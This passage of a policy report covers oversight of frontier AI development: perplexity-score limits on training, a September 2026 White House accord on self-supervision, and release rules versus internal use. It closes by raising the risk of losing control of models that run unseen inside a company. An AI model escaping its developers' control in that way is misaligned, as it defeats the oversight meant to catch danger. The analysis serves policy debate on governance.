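Another practical advantage of the measure is that developers can calculate the score during training and stop before it crosses the threshold, whereas they discover many dangerous abilities only after the model is finished.

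Comparing models from different companies is harder because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested measuring the error per byte of text instead. A model that averages 0.8 nats per token, with four bytes to a token, scores about 0.29 bits per byte. So does a model that averages 1.0 nats per token with five bytes to a token, although its raw score looks worse. Companies would still need a common set of test documents. Microsoft could report a directly comparable score for its own model only because OpenAI let it use the same test and both companies divide text in the same way.

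Even an honest score would leave out the gains from later training, a weakness Pachocki acknowledges, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. A developer at the limit could therefore keep improving its model through later training, and could do so in private. OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly three years of progress.

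A company that cheated on these tests would try to make its best model look worse than it is, perhaps by submitting an older version, whereas in most tests companies want to look good. An embedded evaluator who could see the training records would be well placed to notice.

Developers do not yet have a limit they could break. PYMNTS reports that Pachocki set no first limit and no date, and The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the plan. Microsoft has endorsed OpenAI's openness about its scores, but that does not commit Microsoft to a ceiling.

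### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

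These terms concern how a company supervises itself, so they could cover internal models without encouraging the company to withhold or release them. An auditor told only to check that a company has a control system would learn little about an unreleased model, but one told to test the system would have to look at what staff were using. Altman has described the accord as a commitment to establish standards and best practices, and suggested that discussing perplexity could help fulfil it.

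| Agreement or proposal | What it commits anyone to | How others could check | What it governs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit them | The evaluators' own reports | Training, internal use and release |
| Amodei's limits on the pace of progress | Nothing until companies agree on terms | Embedded evaluators | Mainly training |
| Common limits based on perplexity | Nothing until companies set a limit | Scores on a shared test | The first stage of training |
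| White House accord | Six companies have promised internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | The auditor | How each company supervises itself |

### Slower releases and faster research

Elon Musk, who supported Amodei's call, described a much weaker form of restraint. According to Outlook India, he expected research to continue at about the same speed but said companies could choose not to release their newest capabilities to the public. A government rule based on that idea would delay public access without slowing development.

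Suppose a developer normally releases each model three months after its staff start using it, and a new law adds a three-month review before release, putting the public six months behind. If the developer's private models double the speed of its research, it would make a year's worth of progress at the old pace in those six months. During that time, customers and independent researchers couldn't test the model, and California would receive perhaps two confidential summaries.

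Some restrictions also cover use inside the company. The June export controls on Fable 5 barred Anthropic's foreign employees, as well as its foreign customers, from the model. Amodei has suggested a wait before a developer may use a new model to build a stronger one. This would restrict only internal use, so it would slow the next model without delaying the release of the current one. Patel's version would also require the developer to release the current model.

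A rule on internal use is much harder to enforce than a rule on release, because outsiders can see whether a company has released a model early but not whether its researchers have started using one. Governments therefore have a practical reason to regulate release first, even though this can enlarge the part of the industry they can't see. Kwon and Casper propose applying the same safety and security requirements to comparable models, whether a company sells them or uses them itself.

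Delaying a model's release without limiting its internal use makes sense when the danger is misuse by customers. It makes less sense when the danger is loss of control, because the model keeps running inside the company and outside users have no chance to notice something wrong.
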